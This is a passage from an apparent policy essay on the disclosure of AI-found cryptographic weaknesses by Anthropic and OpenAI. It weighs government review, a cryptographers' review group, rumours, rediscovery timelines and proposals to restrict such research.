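where n is the size of each component. This grows much more slowly than the exponential running time of older attacks, but the advantage appears only when n is large. The two lattice-based standards that the US government has adopted keep n at 256 and add components when they need more security. The following comparison, with invented formulas, shows why a method that wins in theory can be useless in practice:

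| n | Older attack, 2^(n/2) steps | New attack, 2^(20(log₂ n)²) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |

In this example, the new attack is faster at 8,192 but far too slow to be practical at 256. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the real attack, which would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The group expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and thought the important question was whether the improvements would reduce the number of operations needed to break codes that people use.

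Much less is public about the withheld findings. They affect some cryptography now in use, but not the government's post-quantum standards, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers. The weaknesses have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics. Vendors cannot patch them as they would a programming mistake, so people who use an affected method have to replace it.

These cases suggest a rough rule. Anthropic published attacks on a proposed method, on a weakened version of a standard, and on standards that the attack could not break in practice. Both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the findings that affect the security of encryption in use. The rule is sensible, but neither company is known to have promised beforehand to follow it.

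### Two ways of handling a finding

| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw them first | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| Time before publication | 14 days from sharing them with cryptographers | No end date announced |
| Public assessment | By named cryptographers, with reasons | By US and British agencies, without details |
| What an outsider can check | The full papers | Almost nothing |

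The government received both sets of findings before the public heard of them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had shared the lattice results with both officials and the review group. The important difference is that independent experts could examine the lattice papers and explain them in public.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises on how to disclose a break in encryption, communicate with the people it affects and prepare for future breaks. Its 21 members, including Green, serve in a personal capacity. Most are professors in the United States, Europe and Asia, and a few work in industry. Otto (2026) pointed out in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that when the group appeared in late November, its website did not explain how it would choose what to review or whether it had any formal authority. The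 group has announced no power to delay or forbid a paper, so it depends on companies to bring it their results and listen to its advice, as the NSA's voluntary review of 1981 depended on authors.

Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, drew attention to the group online and then had to explain that it was independent of the company. Its first statement gave some reason to believe this. The members welcomed Anthropic's work but did not exaggerate its importance. They advised people to keep moving to post-quantum codes, choose the highest level of security each application could support, and combine codes based on different mathematics. They also urged AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent. Failed attacks help defenders by showing which codes have survived a serious attempt.

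The lattice papers were an easy test, however, because nobody's messages were in danger, Anthropic wanted to publish, and the wait was only two weeks. This case does not show what would happen if the group advised a company to wait two years, or if a company wanted to publish against the group's advice.

Sending the withheld findings to the whole group would also have risked a leak. If each party had a 1% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, 21 members would keep a secret only about 81% of the time. Instead, a few members could have checked the findings and confirmed publicly that there was no immediate threat. Some members may in fact have seen them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, wrote that academic cryptographers had been largely silent and that, as he understood it, those who knew had sworn to secrecy. He thought that anyone who spoke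 out would risk losing access to information about the most important event in their field.

### How partial disclosure fed rumours

The speculation began before either company had announced anything. *Nature* published a story on 26 November about a possible breakthrough, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). Weis then pointed people to the review group's new website, which listed well-known cryptographers and promised a statement. Readers took the existence of an emergency committee as evidence of an emergency, which Knodel found ironic because experts had set up the group to give measured advice.

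Publishing the lattice papers and the group's assessment on 30 November should have calmed people down. Two days later the NSA announced discoveries without saying what they were, and some people reasonably assumed the NSA meant the lattice papers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the warning as a response to the papers. Matishak and Martin noticed that the connection was unclear, because the NSA had referred to several companies and had not changed its advice on lattice-based codes. The companies did not clarify this until 5 December.

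The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of internet traffic, wrote that it had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, published a short statement late on 3 December that named no affected methods. Soghoian noted that NIST's home page did not link to the statement. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

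Outsiders also searched the official advice for clues. The NSA had published a list of methods for operators to remove, and a respected programmer inferred from it which ones the secret findings probably concerned. A well-known security writer passed on a similar claim from a source. Whether or not they were right, the government could hardly avoid giving such clues, because it had to tell people which encryption to replace. Even reassuring people that the post-quantum standards are unaffected helps an attacker a little, because it leaves fewer places to look.

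Knodel concluded that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That was good advice for the lattice papers, when everyone needed to wait only a few days. It works less well for the withheld findings, because thousands of organisations have to act before the details can safely be published, and they need a reason to spend the money. Soghoian worried that frightened organisations would instead rush the replacement and break important systems. An independent assessment of the urgency, even without the mathematics, might have helped with both problems.

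### How long could the companies keep the secret?

Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, so a third developer could plausibly find some soon. Because several companies are using similar models to search the same mathematics, the wait could be much shorter than the roughly six years that British intelligence alone knew about public-key cryptography.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The companies said they had separately found weaknesses, but they may not have found the same ones. They also kept the dates secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how far apart the discoveries were. And the two companies are not fully independent, because both are American, they hire from the same universities, and their researchers read the same papers.

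One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If finding these weaknesses mainly requires a good enough model, and Anthropic had found them by October, when it reportedly paused its research, a Chinese developer with a comparable model could find them around January 2027 if it was looking. The two companies plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems. NIST has said it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

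The delay could be longer. The search may need expert supervision or unusually strong models, and a mathematical weakness must still be developed into a working attack. If VandeHei's sources are right, even the American companies would need a great deal of computing power to break any encryption.

But the announcement may have shortened the delay, because rivals learned from it that there is something to find. In the earlier model of rediscovery, five groups that each had a success rate of 0.1 a year, an invented figure, would take two years on average. If the news led them to quadruple their effort, and their success rate rose in proportion, the average wait would fall to six months. The government was probably still right to announce something, since secrecy without repairs would have left everyone exposed whenever a rival succeeded. But with a shorter wait, the warning was worth giving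 only if people act on it quickly.

Replacing the encryption also does not protect messages that have already been recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. An embargo on a software flaw can end when most users have installed the patch. But keeping these findings secret may benefit someone for decades, so the companies and the government will have to decide when the remaining harm is small enough to allow publication. They have not announced a date or a test for making that decision.

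A sealed record, such as a published hash, would at least have let outsiders check the history later. Anthropic already publishes hashes of software flaws it has not disclosed, but the joint statement includes no hash of the encryption findings. A hash with a reliable date would, however, have revealed part of the timeline that the companies wanted to hide.

### Should the government decide?

OpenAI's Sam Altman defended government control on a podcast released on 6 December. He called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide how companies do it and "who sees what when". He treated encryption as a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, so his argument does not automatically extend to other AI research.

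There are good reasons for this view. The NSA probably knows more than any company about which government systems use a weak method and which adversaries are recording their messages. VandeHei thought it was the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. He also reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. That is a reason to pause research as well as withhold papers, because spies could still steal unpublished results.

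Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, objected to the pause more than to the secrecy. She supported careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten codes in use, particularly when people need time to prepare, but distinguished this from slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argued that people trust a code because many capable researchers have failed to break it, and that if friendly researchers stop trying, nobody learns which codes are weak until an enemy attacks them. She also doubted that mathematical discoveries would stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many others made the same argument. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*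 (Geller, 2026) reported that both large companies and independent experts thought research controls would hurt national security.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's article in their joint statement to support the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. This seems to conflict with Altman's remarks a day later, though someone can accept the government's right to decide and still want it to decide differently.

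Soghoian was blunter, telling Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is convincing as a long-run prediction but less so as an objection to a short delay, which could be useful even if China catches up in three months, provided that defenders use the time. But a pause in research also shrinks the American lead. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If China is 90 days behind and did not pause, about two-thirds of the American lead in this subject may be gone.

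Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, cited two earlier cases in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026). In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. Independent computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. If Blaze had needed the government's permission to look for flaws, the government might have put a faulty device into wide use. The second case was the NSA's secret influence over a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST withdrew after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

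That second case raises a problem because the NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and a first look at every important finding would help it do both. Soghoian asked whether the agency had already known of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it discovers, but he thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies involved in these decisions.

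The NSA's behaviour in December counts somewhat in its favour. It publicly urged people to abandon weak methods, and according to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than companies had expected. An agency that cared only about exploiting the weaknesses would have kept quiet for longer. Still, the companies already knew about the weaknesses and other developers might soon have found them, so the NSA may have had little secrecy left to protect.

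The proposal for security clearances would create a different problem, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens and AI companies employ specialists from all over the world. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers feared the government would classify their own work and then forbid them to read it. At least five of the review group's 21 members work outside the United States, so a clearance rule could also exclude some of the people best able to check the findings. Americans who accepted clearances might have to submit their later writing for review long after they had changed jobs.

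The three reported proposals should therefore be judged separately. A first look would warn the government without necessarily stopping any research, and Goldwasser's position allows it if the agency has to reply quickly. Limits on commercial models could keep ordinary criminals from getting an attack, but they would also hinder honest researchers who test codes. Clearances would restrain the most people and seem likely to do the most harm to defenders.

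### Commitment or compliance?

The table applies the five conditions to the withheld findings as things stand, and to the rules that the NSA is reportedly considering.

| Condition | Withheld findings now | Reported proposals, if they became binding |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | None published | "Significant" findings and "sensitive" work, so far undefined |
| Observer who can see a breach | The NSA and other officials, who know what the companies found | The NSA, through its first look |
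| Penalty larger than the gain | None announced | Unknown |
| No power for the company to amend alone | Not met, as far as anyone outside can tell | Met, though the government could change the rules |
| Coverage of everyone able to publish | Anthropic and OpenAI | American companies, to an unknown extent |

The present arrangement clearly meets only the condition about an observer. If either company posted its methods online, officials would recognise them at once, which is an improvement on most promises about publication.

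It is harder to call the arrangement a commitment device, because neither company is known to have promised, before making the discovery, to let the government decide about publication. They described "close consultation", which does not specify who makes the final decision. They may have signed unannounced secrecy agreements, and employees who learned classified details from officials could face prosecution for revealing them. But the companies' own models produced the mathematics, and the government's legal power to suppress such a discovery is doubtful when it did not fund the work.

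The companies also had little reason to publish. The discovery would bring them prestige, but releasing it now could endanger their own systems, their customers and the banks that hold their money, and they would take the blame for any attack that followed. The gain from publishing, G in the earlier examples, may well have been negative. If so, they would have stayed silent without any pressure, and we can't infer from their silence how strongly the government could bind a company that wanted to publish.

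The reported pauses are better evidence of the government's influence, because Anthropic and OpenAI defended this kind of research in public but, according to Reuters, stopped it at the NSA's request. The companies had good reasons to cooperate after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. VandeHei reported that the administration had also privately rejected or pulled back several models, and likened the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects to need approval for its next model may think it unwise to refuse a request about cryptography.

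On the public evidence, this was voluntary compliance under pressure. It worked quickly, and the secret reportedly held for months. A formal rule would have taken longer to write and might have failed in court. But such pressure depends on what officials want at the time. They could just as easily use it to suppress a finding the public needs to know about, and nobody could challenge a request the government had never acknowledged.

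The parties whose interests aligned in December may also come to disagree. Once Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced their own encryption, publishing will endanger them less, and whichever company publishes first could claim the credit. The NSA may still want silence, to protect old messages or to read other countries' messages. Neither side has announced a rule that would settle such a disagreement.
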